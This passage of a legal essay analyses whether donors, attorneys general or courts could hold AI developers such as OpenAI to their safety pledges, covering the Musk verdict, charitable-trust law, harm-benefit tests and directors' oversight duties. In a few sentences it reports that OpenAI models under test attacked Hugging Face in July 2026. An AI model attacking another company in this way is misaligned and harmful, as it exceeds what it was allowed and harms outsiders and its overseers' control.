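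OpenAI replied that Musk had given without conditions and that its nonprofit now held a stake worth about $200 billion. In closing arguments, one of OpenAI's lawyers called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The 2017 emails show that this was overstated, but the lawyer could not have said it at all if there had been signed terms for the gifts.

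The judge told the jurors that a gift for general purposes creates no trust. Her example of a specific purpose was a gift to a hospital for research "on a particular disease". In January she had used a broader example, medical research in general. Although the newer example isn't a legal test, jurors who took it literally would have wanted a purpose narrower than safe AI for humanity.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not reach this question because of a dispute over whether he had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of trust, so his claim was too late if, before August 5, 2021, he knew or should have known that he had one. The defendants pointed to OpenAI's 2019 subsidiary and to a September 2020 tweet in which Musk said Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Musk answered that the earlier deals had not seemed like a breach to him and that the 2023 deal was fundamentally different.

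On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reports that they needed to answer only two of the eight questions on the form. The jury did not decide whether there was a trust or whether anyone had breached it, so MLex is wrong to describe the verdict as a finding that OpenAI did not breach the trust.

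The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" rather than technical. The verdict was a real finding about Musk's delay, but it did not advance the question of the trust beyond where it stood in January.

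Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026). Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that his lawyer planned to ask for permission to appeal before the judge dealt with his remaining claims. Press coverage from the days after the verdict mentions the oral ruling and these plans, but no written findings or filed appeal.

Under the federal rules, a judge who uses an advisory jury must make her own findings of fact. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes the law professor Shari Diamond, who says such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. Musk would therefore be appealing the judge's own finding about what he knew and when. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings, and Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes the judge as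 saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. If Musk won the appeal, the most likely result would be another hearing in the trial court, not a ruling that OpenAI had broken its promises.

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on donors' right to sue in January, although The Next Web later concluded that the verdict had left the question unanswered. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, because it is a single trial judge's reading of California law.

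### A donor who has read the safety framework

Musk made his last payment three years before Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, so his case did not involve a safety framework. Suppose a donor reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and then gives the OpenAI Foundation $1 million, and OpenAI Group later releases a model without running a test that the framework called for.

The donor could easily find a specific pledge, since a promised test is far more definite than a promise to be open. But section 17510.8 governs how a charity uses contributions, while the framework governs how a company develops and releases models. The Foundation could spend the whole million on curing diseases, as its appeal had said, while the company skipped the test. Musk's terms had the same weakness, because they concerned OpenAI's structure and openness rather than what his dollars would buy.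 Gonzalez Rogers was still willing to treat them as possible terms of a trust, so a California court might treat a safety pledge the same way.

A lot would depend on the wording of the appeal. These four are invented:

| The appeal | What it would probably do |
|---|---|
| "Help us make AGI benefit everyone." | Limit the gift only to the Foundation's general purpose |
| "Your gift will pay for tests of biological risk." | Restrict the money to those tests |
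| "We never release a model before testing it. Please support us." | Give the donor an argument that testing was a term of the gift |
| "If we release a model without these tests, we will return your gift." | Give the donor a right to the money back |

Under the second appeal, the Foundation could keep its promise even if the company broke the framework, as long as the million was spent on testing. Only the fourth appeal would clearly help a donor under the rule in the Connecticut case. But she might also lose the tax deduction, because federal rules deny one unless the chance that the gift will fail is "so remote as to be negligible".

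The donor must also show that somebody used the pledge to raise money. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI Group applies to its own models, isn't a fundraising document. She could show this if the Foundation quoted the framework in a fundraising appeal, or if an executive cited it while asking her for a donation on the Foundation's behalf.

The duty under section 17510.8 starts when the charity accepts the money, and the section does not mention reliance. But to establish fraud in California, a donor must prove that she reasonably relied on the statement. Reliance would also help show that the pledge was a term of the gift and not just something she had read. A donor who had followed the news about developers loosening their frameworks could face the same questions Musk did about his suspicions in 2017. Her best protection is an email, sent before she pays, that names the pledge and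 says she is giving because of it. If the charity then takes the money, she has a good argument that the email is part of the gift instrument.

Finally, she needs to identify the money she gave. The defendants argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before the three-year period ran out, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. A million dollars is easy to trace in a separate testing fund, but in a general account it may be spent within days. The likely remedy is also small. A court could order the Foundation to restore the million and spend it properly, but it would be very unlikely to make OpenAI Group withdraw a model because of one donor's gift.

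She would also have to act quickly, because developers announce most changes to their frameworks, and a court could easily decide that she should have known about a weaker rule from the day it appeared.

### Why investors and customers are outside the rule

Investors pay for shares or a claim on profits, and customers pay for a service. Neither group makes a charitable contribution, so section 17510.8 doesn't protect them. If a developer misled them about safety, they would have to rely on securities, contract or consumer law. The article of the California code containing section 17510.8 also covers sales in which the seller promises part of the price to charity, but an ordinary ChatGPT subscription isn't sold that way.

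Rules about gifts do not cover most of the money. Microsoft put $13.75 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2024, about 360 times what Musk gave, and received rights to profits in return. Anthropic is not a charity. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in the company, which it must use for its charitable purpose but did not receive from a donor.

To get around that last point, Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the $38 million Musk gave. If courts accepted that method, a fairly small restricted gift made early enough could limit how a developer uses a large part of its assets. No court has ruled on the method in this case, because the jury returned its verdict when Wazzan was an hour into his testimony.

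### If the framework can be amended

A framework that reserves the developer's right to change it is much harder to turn into a term of a gift. A donor who relies on the framework has to accept all of it, including the amendment clause. At most, she could claim that the developer promised to follow whichever version was in force. The developer would keep that promise if it removed a test from the framework before releasing a model without that test, but the amendment clause would not excuse skipping a test the framework still required.

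The donor could answer with *Hahnemann*. State law already let charities amend their purposes when Converse set up her trust, and the court did not treat this as Converse's consent to any new use of the money. But the hospital's bylaws included a promise never to conflict with the trust, whereas a clause reserving the right to amend gives donors notice that the pledge may change. The donor would have a stronger argument if the appeal had quoted the pledge without mentioning that the developer could change it, because she could then rely on the appeal rather than the framework.

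A donor who wants more certainty should specify the dated version of the framework in a signed gift agreement. The Foundation would then need her consent or a court's approval to release the restriction, even if OpenAI Group later changed its policy.

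## When harm cancels charitable or public benefit

A critic could argue that releasing a model that threatens enough people can't serve a purpose of benefiting humanity, whether or not the developer's framework allowed it. English and American authorities have both accepted versions of this argument, but mostly to decide whether an organization counts as a charity, and seldom to stop a charity from doing something dangerous.

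### Weighing harm in English law

In the leading English case, the National Anti-Vivisection Society claimed a tax exemption for its investment income of about £2,877. The society wanted Parliament to ban all experiments on living animals, including painless ones. The tax commissioners found that animal experiments had produced many valuable cures, and they thought the damage a ban would do to medical research and public health far outweighed any moral benefit. They allowed the exemption anyway because they felt bound by a judge's 1895 decision that anti-vivisection societies were charities.

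In *National Anti-Vivisection Society v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1947), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the society, which had argued that a court cannot weigh a moral benefit against a physical one. Lord Wright saw no difficulty in weighing the two, and thought a court had to consider all the consequences, including those it could only foresee or imagine. Lord Simonds called it a "strange and bewildering idea" that judges should disregard the evils that would follow if the society succeeded.

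The society also lost on the ground that changing the law is a political purpose and therefore not charitable. According to Radan's *Antivivisection and Charity*, British and Australian courts have since consistently followed or approved the decision.

Lord Porter dissented. He saw no way to decide how much evidence would be enough if witnesses disagreed about whether a gift did any good. This objection was weak in that case because the evidence was so one-sided, but it is much stronger when experts disagree, as they do about AI.

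In *The Independent Schools Council v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2011), critics of private education argued that fee-charging schools harmed social mobility. The Upper Tribunal accepted that a court must balance benefit against harm whenever someone alleges harm and supports it with evidence. But it required a "clear case" before harm could defeat an ordinarily charitable purpose, and thought the critics' research fell far short of that standard. It also thought the dispute depended on social and political values and was for politicians to settle.

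Two of the tribunal's remarks would help a critic of an AI developer. It said that a purpose can fail because of how an organization carries it out, even if other ways would be charitable. It also said that a school could not deny responsibility for its part in a harm that many schools caused together, though someone would still have to show that the school had contributed.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, applies these cases in its guidance. Under its *Public benefit* (2013), the Commission counts harm where it is "reasonable to expect that it will result" from the organization's purpose. It relies on evidence, not personal views, and the more obvious the benefit, the clearer and more substantial the evidence of harm must be. The harm can be to people, property or the environment, according to its *Public benefit rules for charities*.

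A developer's own test results would be good evidence under this standard, while an open letter from worried scientists probably wouldn't be enough by itself. A model that helps millions of students and doctors has an obvious benefit, so a critic would find it hard to show that the harm outweighs it.

### Illegality and public policy in American law

American authorities refuse charitable status to an organization whose purpose is illegal or contrary to public policy. They don't usually weigh benefits against harms.

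In 1970 the IRS stopped granting tax exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race. Bob Jones University and Goldsboro Christian Schools argued that they qualified automatically because they were educational. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), holding that an exempt institution must serve the public interest, and that its purpose must not be "so at odds with the common community conscience" that it undermines any benefit it would otherwise provide.

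The Court said that officials should declare an institution uncharitable only where there is "no doubt" that its activity violates a fundamental public policy. Racial discrimination in education met that standard because Congress, several presidents and the courts had all condemned it over the previous quarter of a century.

The American Law Institute has since adopted similar wording in its 2021 *Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, which confines the rule to "the rare case" where a purpose violates "a widely accepted and critically important view of justice" (quoted in Gallanis, 2025, *Is Racial Discrimination Ever Charitable?*). A plaintiff would prefer its older *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, which refers to "public policy" without the word "fundamental", but the newer text deals specifically with charities.

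No comparable agreement exists about releasing dangerous AI models. Federal law and an international treaty both ban biological weapons, but a policy against making such weapons isn't obviously a policy against releasing a general-purpose model that might help somebody make one. Public policy on releasing models could change. The Court pointed out that in 1894, when Congress first exempted charities from income tax, nobody would have regarded segregated schools as contrary to public policy.

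### Harmful purposes and harmful conduct

The anti-vivisection society lost because its success would have been harmful. OpenAI can't lose on that ground, because its purpose of making AGI benefit humanity would be just as charitable even if AGI turned out to be a disaster.

A charity founded simply to build AGI would be more at risk of having its purpose found harmful. Lord Simonds said that if growing knowledge shows a charity's purpose to be "truly detrimental to the community", its trustees must apply for cy pres and adopt a different one. With OpenAI's wording of its purpose, the complaint will almost always be about how the organization pursues a good purpose.

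There is less authority on that kind of complaint. In a footnote to *Bob Jones*, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether an organization that benefits the public could lose its exemption because some of its activities broke the law or violated public policy. The schools in that case served a good purpose, education, but the Court thought that discrimination affected everything they taught, so it didn't try to separate the education from the discrimination.

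In *Rev. Rul. 75-384* (1975), the IRS refused a tax exemption to a group that promoted world peace by nonviolent means. The group's main activity was organizing protests at which it urged people to block traffic, disrupt government work and stop the movement of military supplies. The IRS reasoned that these activities "demonstrate an illegal purpose". It stressed that the group had planned the offenses, so refusal did not risk punishing a charity for an isolated or accidental one.

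Most charities that break the law don't plan their work around breaking it. An IRS training article by Wright and Rotz, *Illegality and Public Policy Considerations*, explains that in these cases the tax exemption depends on whether the illegal activity is "substantial", which covers both its amount and its seriousness. In a 1971 memorandum quoted in the article, the agency's lawyers wrote that a charity would have to break local pollution rules a great many times to lose its exemption, but would lose it if even 0.01% of its activities "were directed to robbing banks".

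A 1991 memorandum on hospitals that rewarded doctors for referring patients identified three aggravating factors:

- The directors and most senior managers had authorized the conduct, knowing it might violate public policy.
- The conduct was central to how the hospital carried out its purpose.
- It could harm the people the hospital existed to serve.

The law firm Adler & Colvin's guide *Nonprofits and ICE* (2025) advises that the more directly a charity's leaders control illegal activity, the more likely the IRS is to consider it substantial.

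These factors can be applied to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The third is easy to satisfy when a charity exists to serve all of humanity, and testing models is central to OpenAI's work. But there is no public evidence that the Foundation's directors knowingly authorized the conduct that led to the attack, and OpenAI didn't plan it as the peace group planned its blockades. The doctrine also begins with a broken law or a clear public policy, so it doesn't reach a release that is merely very dangerous. (Directors who knowingly break the law face a separate rule, whether or not anyone comes to harm.)

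British authorities are more willing to count lawful but harmful conduct against a charity. The Charity Commission's *Public benefit* (2013) analysis of the case law quotes a judge's ruling on Catholic Care, an adoption charity that wanted to turn away same-sex couples. The judge said a charity's activities must "yield a net public benefit" after allowing for any harm from its methods.

Scotland's charity regulator, OSCR, looks directly at what an organization does. In one example in its *Disbenefit* (2025), an applicant had improved the care of children in overseas orphanages, but one person had performed medical procedures there without formal qualifications and was going to continue. OSCR accepted that the organization had charitable purposes and benefited the public, but refused to register it because the risk of a death outweighed that benefit.

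This is the closest parallel to an AI developer releasing a useful model without proper safeguards. The parallel is limited because OSCR considered the danger highly likely, while the worst dangers from AI may be quite unlikely for any single model.

Even if the harm argument succeeded in one of these forms, it might have little effect. The organization usually loses its tax exemption or its place on a register. OpenAI Group and Anthropic have no charitable exemption to lose. The Foundation does, but losing it wouldn't stop OpenAI Group from releasing a model, and state law would still require the Foundation to use its assets for its charitable purpose.

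To stop a release, an attorney general would have to show that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to further its purpose. The cases about charitable status help indirectly, because if an activity is so harmful that a new organization devoted to it couldn't become a charity, the directors of an existing charity can hardly claim that the activity furthers a charitable purpose. The Charity Commission reasons similarly when it derives the duty to run a charity for the public benefit from the rule that a charity's purpose must be for the public benefit. But it also accepts that trustees acting properly can usually choose from a range of decisions.

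A smaller remedy is available when the harm comes from a single term. Gallanis describes an example from the 2021 *Restatement* in which a donor pays for medical lectures at a university but restricts them to outdated textbooks whose treatments would endanger public health. The restriction is invalid, but the university remains a charity and can still hold the lectures. Similarly, a court could forbid a single release it thought indefensible without questioning OpenAI's purpose.

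### Delaware's definition of public benefit

Under section 362 of Delaware's corporation law, a PBC's specific public benefit must be "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on one or more categories of people, entities, communities or interests. Effects on stockholders as stockholders don't count. The effect can be of almost any kind, including medical, scientific or technological.

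The definition doesn't contain the word "net". Read literally, it covers a company that helps one group and harms everyone else, such as one whose chemical plant provides jobs for a town and poisons the river below it. Delaware's drafters could have ruled this out by adopting the wording of a model law that many other states, including California, have followed. Under that law, a benefit corporation must pursue a material positive impact on society and the environment, "taken as a whole".

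There are two arguments for a net reading. The first is that Section 362 also describes a PBC as a company intended to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner", which is hard to reconcile with ignoring serious harm to outsiders. The second, better argument is that even the literal reading requires a company to count harm *within* the group it has promised to benefit. A drug that cures ten patients and kills a hundred doesn't have a positive effect on patients. Under the literal reading, the chemical plant can still ignore the people downstream because it named only the town. OpenAI and Anthropic named humanity, which includes everyone, so the two readings are nearly the same for them.

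Not every harmful release breaches section 362. The section's definition of public benefit governs what a company may write in its certificate, and both companies' stated benefits plainly qualify. Harm from a particular release matters because the directors must balance the interests of the people the release materially affects, and because the benefit stated in each certificate is a benefit to humanity.

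### A worked example

Suppose an AI company has a model that would speed up medical research. If the company releases it now, there is a 90% chance that it will save 200,000 lives over the next two years, or 180,000 lives on average. The company's leaders think there is a 0.1% chance that somebody will use it to start a pandemic that kills 50 million people, while its safety team puts that chance at 1%. Waiting three months would give the company time to add safeguards that cut this risk by 90%, but would reduce the benefit by an eighth. All these numbers are invented.

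The leaders estimate that the pandemic would kill 50,000 people on average, so an immediate release would save 130,000 lives overall. The safety team estimates 500,000 deaths, in which case the release would kill far more people than it saves.

| Average lives saved, after subtracting deaths | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 130,000 | −320,000 |
| Release in three months, with safeguards | 152,500 | 107,500 |
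| Never release | 0 | 0 |

An immediate release does more good than harm if the risk is below 0.36%, or about 1 in 280. One of the two estimates is above that threshold and the other is below it, and a judge could not determine by experiment which is right.

#### Who does the weighing

If a court weighed the benefit against the harm itself under the English rule, it would need a clear case of harm. It would hear the leaders' experts and the safety team's experts, as Lord Porter feared, and would probably conclude that the harm wasn't clear. The developer would then win even if the safety team was right. If the directors do the weighing and a court only reviews their process, they can choose either side's estimate as long as they have a decent reason.

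Both sides agree that waiting is better than releasing now. Even on the leaders' estimate, the delay would lead to 22,500 deaths and the safeguards would prevent 45,000. But the harm argument compares a release with no release at all, and on the leaders' estimate an immediate release still does more good than harm, so the harm doesn't cancel the benefit. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the directors were careless in ignoring a safer way to get most of the same benefit.

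#### Whether uncertain harm counts

In the anti-vivisection case, the harm was entirely in the future, since Parliament hadn't banned the experiments and probably wasn't going to. The House of Lords still asked what would happen if the society succeeded, and didn't discount the harm for the low odds of success.

That makes sense for harm that would follow from achieving an organization's aim, but not for a pandemic, which the developer is trying to prevent. If courts assumed that every possible accident would happen, no hospital could be a charity, so a court has to consider how likely the harm is.

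The Charity Commission's standard seems to go too far in the other direction. Nobody would ordinarily "expect" something with a 1% chance. A court that read the guidance literally would leave out the pandemic and credit the release with saving 180,000 lives. OSCR's requirement of "actual or likely" harm has the same problem. Under either standard, a charity could take a 1% chance of killing 50 million people as long as it also did some good, which can't be right. The regulators were probably thinking of schools and clinics, where harms too unlikely to expect are usually also too small to matter.

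American accident law has a more sensible approach. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. The table uses the same comparison. Hand's test is for carelessness, not charitable purpose, but it shows that judges can weigh small chances of very large losses.

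The method becomes harder to use as the possible loss grows. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, the break-even risk in the example would fall to about 1 in 44,000. If the court also counted future generations, which it might do because of the words "long term" in Anthropic's certificate, almost any risk would be too high. Judges would probably refuse to count future generations, because the result would depend almost entirely on how many future people they chose to include.

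#### What a broken threshold adds

Suppose the developer's framework forbids releasing a model without extra safeguards if the risk of a pandemic is above 0.05%. Real thresholds mostly describe what a model can do rather than give a probability, but a number makes the point clearer. The leaders believe the risk is 0.1% and release the model without the safeguards. They have broken the framework, but by their own estimate the release still saves 130,000 lives on average.

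A sensible developer sets its threshold well below the point where harm would equal benefit, because its estimates may be wrong. A breach therefore shows that the developer had once decided not to run this risk without more protection, but not that it thought the harm would outweigh the benefit.

The threshold does go some way toward answering Lord Porter. A judge who can't choose between two sets of experts can at least ask what the developer considered acceptable before it had this model to sell. The directors would then have to explain what had changed, and a new test result would be a much better explanation than a competitor's launch date. (Whether competition can justify a risky release is a separate argument.)

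A written comparison of the risks and benefits, such as one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, would be better evidence than the threshold. If a report concluded that the risks of a release outweighed its benefits and the company released the model anyway, the court wouldn't need to weigh them itself. If the report reached the opposite conclusion and gave good reasons, it would help the directors even if they had broken a threshold.

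## How far courts defer to a charity's directors

Directors challenged in court over the release of a risky model will usually say that they considered the danger and judged the release worthwhile. Even a judge who would have decided differently will normally let that decision stand. This deference protects directors of charities as well as companies, though directors can lose that protection.

### The business judgment rule in a charity

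Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith. Unless a plaintiff disproves one of these, the court upholds any decision that has a rational explanation. Courts defer partly because judges know less about the work than directors do, and usually hear about a decision after it has gone wrong, when the warning signs look more obvious than they did at the time.

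Delaware extended this rule to charities in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). Fred M. Kirby set up a charitable foundation in 1931. By 1984 his grandson was its only remaining member, with the power to elect its directors. He secretly made his wife and four children members, and two years later they removed his three siblings from the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined them.

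The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for Fred. It said that judges may not question the wisdom of a charity's "facially valid decisions", just as they may not question the wisdom of a company's. Fred had been deceitful, but nobody had shown that he had profited or that the foundation had suffered. The foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million while he managed it.

Fred had also violated the foundation's certificate by serving as its only member for 11 years. The certificate required at least three members at all times. The court agreed that he had violated it but gave no remedy, because he had filled the vacancies by then and the delay had not threatened the foundation. A safety framework ranks far below a certificate, so an attorney general who could show only that directors had ignored their framework, without endangering the mission, would have little chance of winning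 in Delaware.

The court did not treat charities exactly like companies. It said that the people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and that any action posing a palpable and identifiable threat to those goals is beyond the corporation's powers. Not For Private Gain relied on this standard in its open letter. The court found no such threat in the Kirby case, so it never had to explain how to recognize one when well-informed people disagree about the danger.

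### The disputed duty of obedience

A New York judge was much less deferential to the board of the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital, which had treated patients since 1869. In January 1999 a cancer center offered to buy the hospital. The board hired an investment bank that would earn 1% of the price if a sale went through, and the bank recommended selling. The directors agreed to take $41 million for buildings appraised at $46 million to $55 million. They planned to close the hospital and open clinics in poorer parts of the city. Two hospital groups offered to keep it open, one of them guaranteeing its losses for five years, but the board wasn't interested.

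The judge, Bernard Fried, refused to approve the sale in *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999). He held that a charity's directors owe a "duty of obedience" to its purposes, and that turning away from its central mission should be a last resort. The board had decided to sell before working out a new mission. He also reasoned that charities should be watched more closely than companies because they have no stockholders to keep their directors in check.

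About six months earlier, the same judge had dismissed a suit by the hospital's surgeons to stop the sale, because they had no right to bring it. He also considered the board's plan under the ordinary business judgment rule and said he could not conclude that the directors' decision was irrational, was in bad faith or violated the rule, as he recalled in *64th Assoc., L.L.C. v Manhattan Eye, Ear, & Throat Hosp* (2006).

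So the plan survived the business judgment rule in May and failed the purpose test in December. This gives only limited support to the idea that the duty of obedience adds something, because the judge had heard 13 days of evidence in between. A New York statute also required the hospital to satisfy him that the sale would promote its purposes, whereas OpenAI doesn't have to satisfy a judge before it releases a model.

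Modern Healthcare (2006) described the duty of obedience even more broadly, as including compliance with a charity's internal policies. If courts accepted that, breaching a safety framework would itself breach the duty. The New York opinion is much narrower, because it concerns the hospital's stated purposes, not its policies.

The American Law Institute's 2021 restatement of charity law makes following the charity's purpose part of the duty of loyalty, not a separate duty of obedience. Directors must act in good faith and in a way they reasonably believe to be in the charity's best interests "in light of its purposes". The duty of care covers how diligently they do so. Horwitz, who led the drafting of the restatement, defends this approach with Aprill in *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits* (2025). Faul and Kumaran, in *Unruly Boards*, also consider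 a standalone duty of obedience largely redundant, whereas *Rediscovering the Duty of Obedience* treats it as the foundation of the duties of loyalty and care.

These writers all agree that directors must serve the purpose, but they disagree about who decides whether the directors did. If obedience is a separate duty, the judge can decide whether a release served humanity. Under the restatement, the judge decides only whether the directors reasonably believed it did. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law*, a director's good-faith belief must also be objectively reasonable. The choice between these rules would matter most if sensible directors had approved a release that turned out to be a terrible mistake. They would probably be protected under the restatement, and in Delaware too unless the threat had been palpable when they voted.

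### Losing the presumption

The Kirby case also involved a conflict of interest. In 1985 the foundation swapped its Alleghany shares, which made up 80% of its assets, for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Fred was Alleghany's chairman, and all four of the foundation's directors held Alleghany stock. The attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which almost completely forbids trustees to deal with themselves.

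The court applied the more flexible corporate rule. Approval by a committee of independent directors would have protected the swap, but the foundation had no independent directors, so the four had to prove that both the bargaining and the price were entirely fair. They won because their lawyer had bargained hard and got the full market price when any other buyer would have wanted a discount. A conflict of interest moves the burden of proof to the directors, but they can still win by proving the deal was fair.

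Directors also lose the presumption if they don't inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's directors approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent. A board that approved a model without asking whether anyone had run the promised tests would be in a similar position, though a board that missed one result among dozens probably wouldn't. Delaware also lets a corporation excuse its directors, in its certificate of incorporation, from paying damages for carelessness, so a plaintiff may get only a court order.

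No certificate can excuse bad faith, which includes knowingly ignoring a duty or acting for some purpose other than the organization's. A Foundation director acts in bad faith if they vote for a model they think is too dangerous in order to support the share price, or if they knowingly let the organization break the law.

### Oversight of a central risk

Often the directors never voted on the thing that went wrong. Delaware's law for these situations comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over accusations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. The judge wrote that directors could be liable for a sustained failure of oversight, but that this was possibly the hardest claim in corporate law to win. The Delaware Supreme Court later held that the claim requires directors either to have never set up any system for learning about problems,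 or to have set one up and then consciously ignored it. Both are forms of bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough.

For two decades before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream, plaintiffs almost always lost. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board's minutes did not mention them. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it.

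The Boeing ruling of 2021 followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and directors heard about safety mostly when managers chose to raise it. According to the complaint, they treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge allowed both kinds of oversight claim to proceed, and the directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle. Neither case reached trial, so the courts decided only that the allegations would be enough if true.

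A developer with a safety framework and a board committee has some kind of oversight system. Whether its directors could be liable for a breach of the framework would depend on what they knew.

| What happened | How a court would probably see it |
|---|---|
| Staff skipped a test, and the company had no way of telling the board | Like Blue Bell, a missing system |
| Staff told the directors about the skipped test, and they did nothing | Like Boeing after the first crash, an ignored warning |
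| Staff hid the skipped test from a reporting system that normally worked | Not the directors' fault |
| The directors discussed the skipped test and approved the release anyway | A decision, which the business judgment rule protects unless they were conflicted, uninformed or in bad faith |

A board that ignores its framework will therefore usually appear to have overridden an oversight system rather than to have lacked one. Under the last row, oddly, directors who openly override their framework are safer from an oversight claim than directors who never ask about it. This makes some sense, because oversight liability exists to punish directors for refusing to inform themselves. But an open override also leaves a record of what the board knew, which a plaintiff can use to argue bad faith.

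OpenAI's lawyers would probably cite a 2022 ruling about SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to get into American government agencies. Stockholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for 26 months. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit because a committee had been responsible for the subject, even if it had reported poorly, and because the complaint didn't show that the directors had broken the law or acted in bad faith. Delaware judges are reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk. That is a serious obstacle, but unlike SolarWinds, the Foundation is a charity that exists to benefit humanity, so a danger to the public isn't just a business risk that its directors may run for profit.

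Courts can hold a charity's directors responsible for poor supervision. In 2015 a federal appeals court, applying Pennsylvania law, upheld a $2.25 million verdict against directors and officers of Lemington Home, a nonprofit nursing home whose board had kept an administrator despite good reason to think she wasn't doing her job.

Since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's directors can no longer argue that they have no reason to expect a model under test to attack another company. That is especially so because, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI has since disclosed several other safety incidents. If something similar happens again and the directors have done little in the meantime, a plaintiff will compare it to Boeing's second crash.

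### The OpenAI Foundation's overlapping boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, all except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, calls this overlap a structural conflict of interest and grades the Foundation as having "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". Two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July.

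Under Delaware law, sitting on the boards of both parties to a deal can create a conflict of interest, even if the director earns nothing extra from those seats. Fred Kirby and his brother stayed away when Alleghany's board approved the share swap. The court still thought their seats on that board could have given them a motive to favor Alleghany when they voted as directors of the foundation.

OpenAI has a good argument that a person on both boards has the same duty on each when deciding safety questions, so the two roles don't conflict. The mission-only rule allows OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when they decide those questions, and the Foundation's directors must do the same. In the Kirby swap, by contrast, a better price for one side was a worse price for the other.

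But the rule doesn't eliminate a director's personal reasons for favoring the company. Stockholders other than the Foundation can remove OpenAI Group directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not for Private Gain. A director who kept blocking releases could therefore lose their seat. Removal would be difficult because the Foundation has a 26% stake, so about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for it. A plaintiff would also want to know how much stock each director holds in OpenAI Group.

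The coalition also worries that the charity's own finances could tempt the safety committee to favor speed, because the Foundation will receive extra shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The directors don't keep the shares, so this isn't a conflict of interest in the usual sense. But under the restatement, their duty is to the charity's purposes, not its wealth, so arguing that the money would fund grants would be a poor defense of a dangerous release.

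The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists business deals involving the directors' own investments. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California. At the time, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held Cerebras shares. The *Report Card* puts Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. The critics call this self-dealing, and a court might well examine the contract for fairness. But a conflict of interest in a chip purchase doesn't remove the court's deference to a decision to release a model unless the plaintiff can connect the two.

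The report card's more useful criticism on safety is that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. Reorganizing staff is normally a matter of business judgment, but it could support an oversight claim if the committee stopped receiving information as a result. The criticism that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission statement is less useful, because that wording was in the tax filings, not the certificate. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried also thinks the change is "not that consequential" because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

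OpenAI says the committee reviews major releases and can delay them, and that most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent of management. Kolter's testimony that the committee has delayed releases is the best evidence for this account, and it makes a claim that the Foundation had no oversight system very hard to win. After the attack, OpenAI also set up a process for disclosing incidents and urged California's governor to require independent audits and shutdown controls. Those steps are welcome, but they can't show that the directors were paying attention in June.

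The critics are right that two directors out of 11 is a weak safeguard. Legally, though, the Foundation kept its promise by appointing the second director on time, and a court can't enforce an "intent" that the attorneys general didn't write into the agreement.

Fried, by contrast, worries that directors who don't answer to investors can do harm. He points to the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to stop sales in Israel and provoked its owner, Unilever, into granting permanent rights to sell there. This is a reasonable argument about how to design a board, but it has little bearing on whether a court should defer to a board whose members have divided loyalties.

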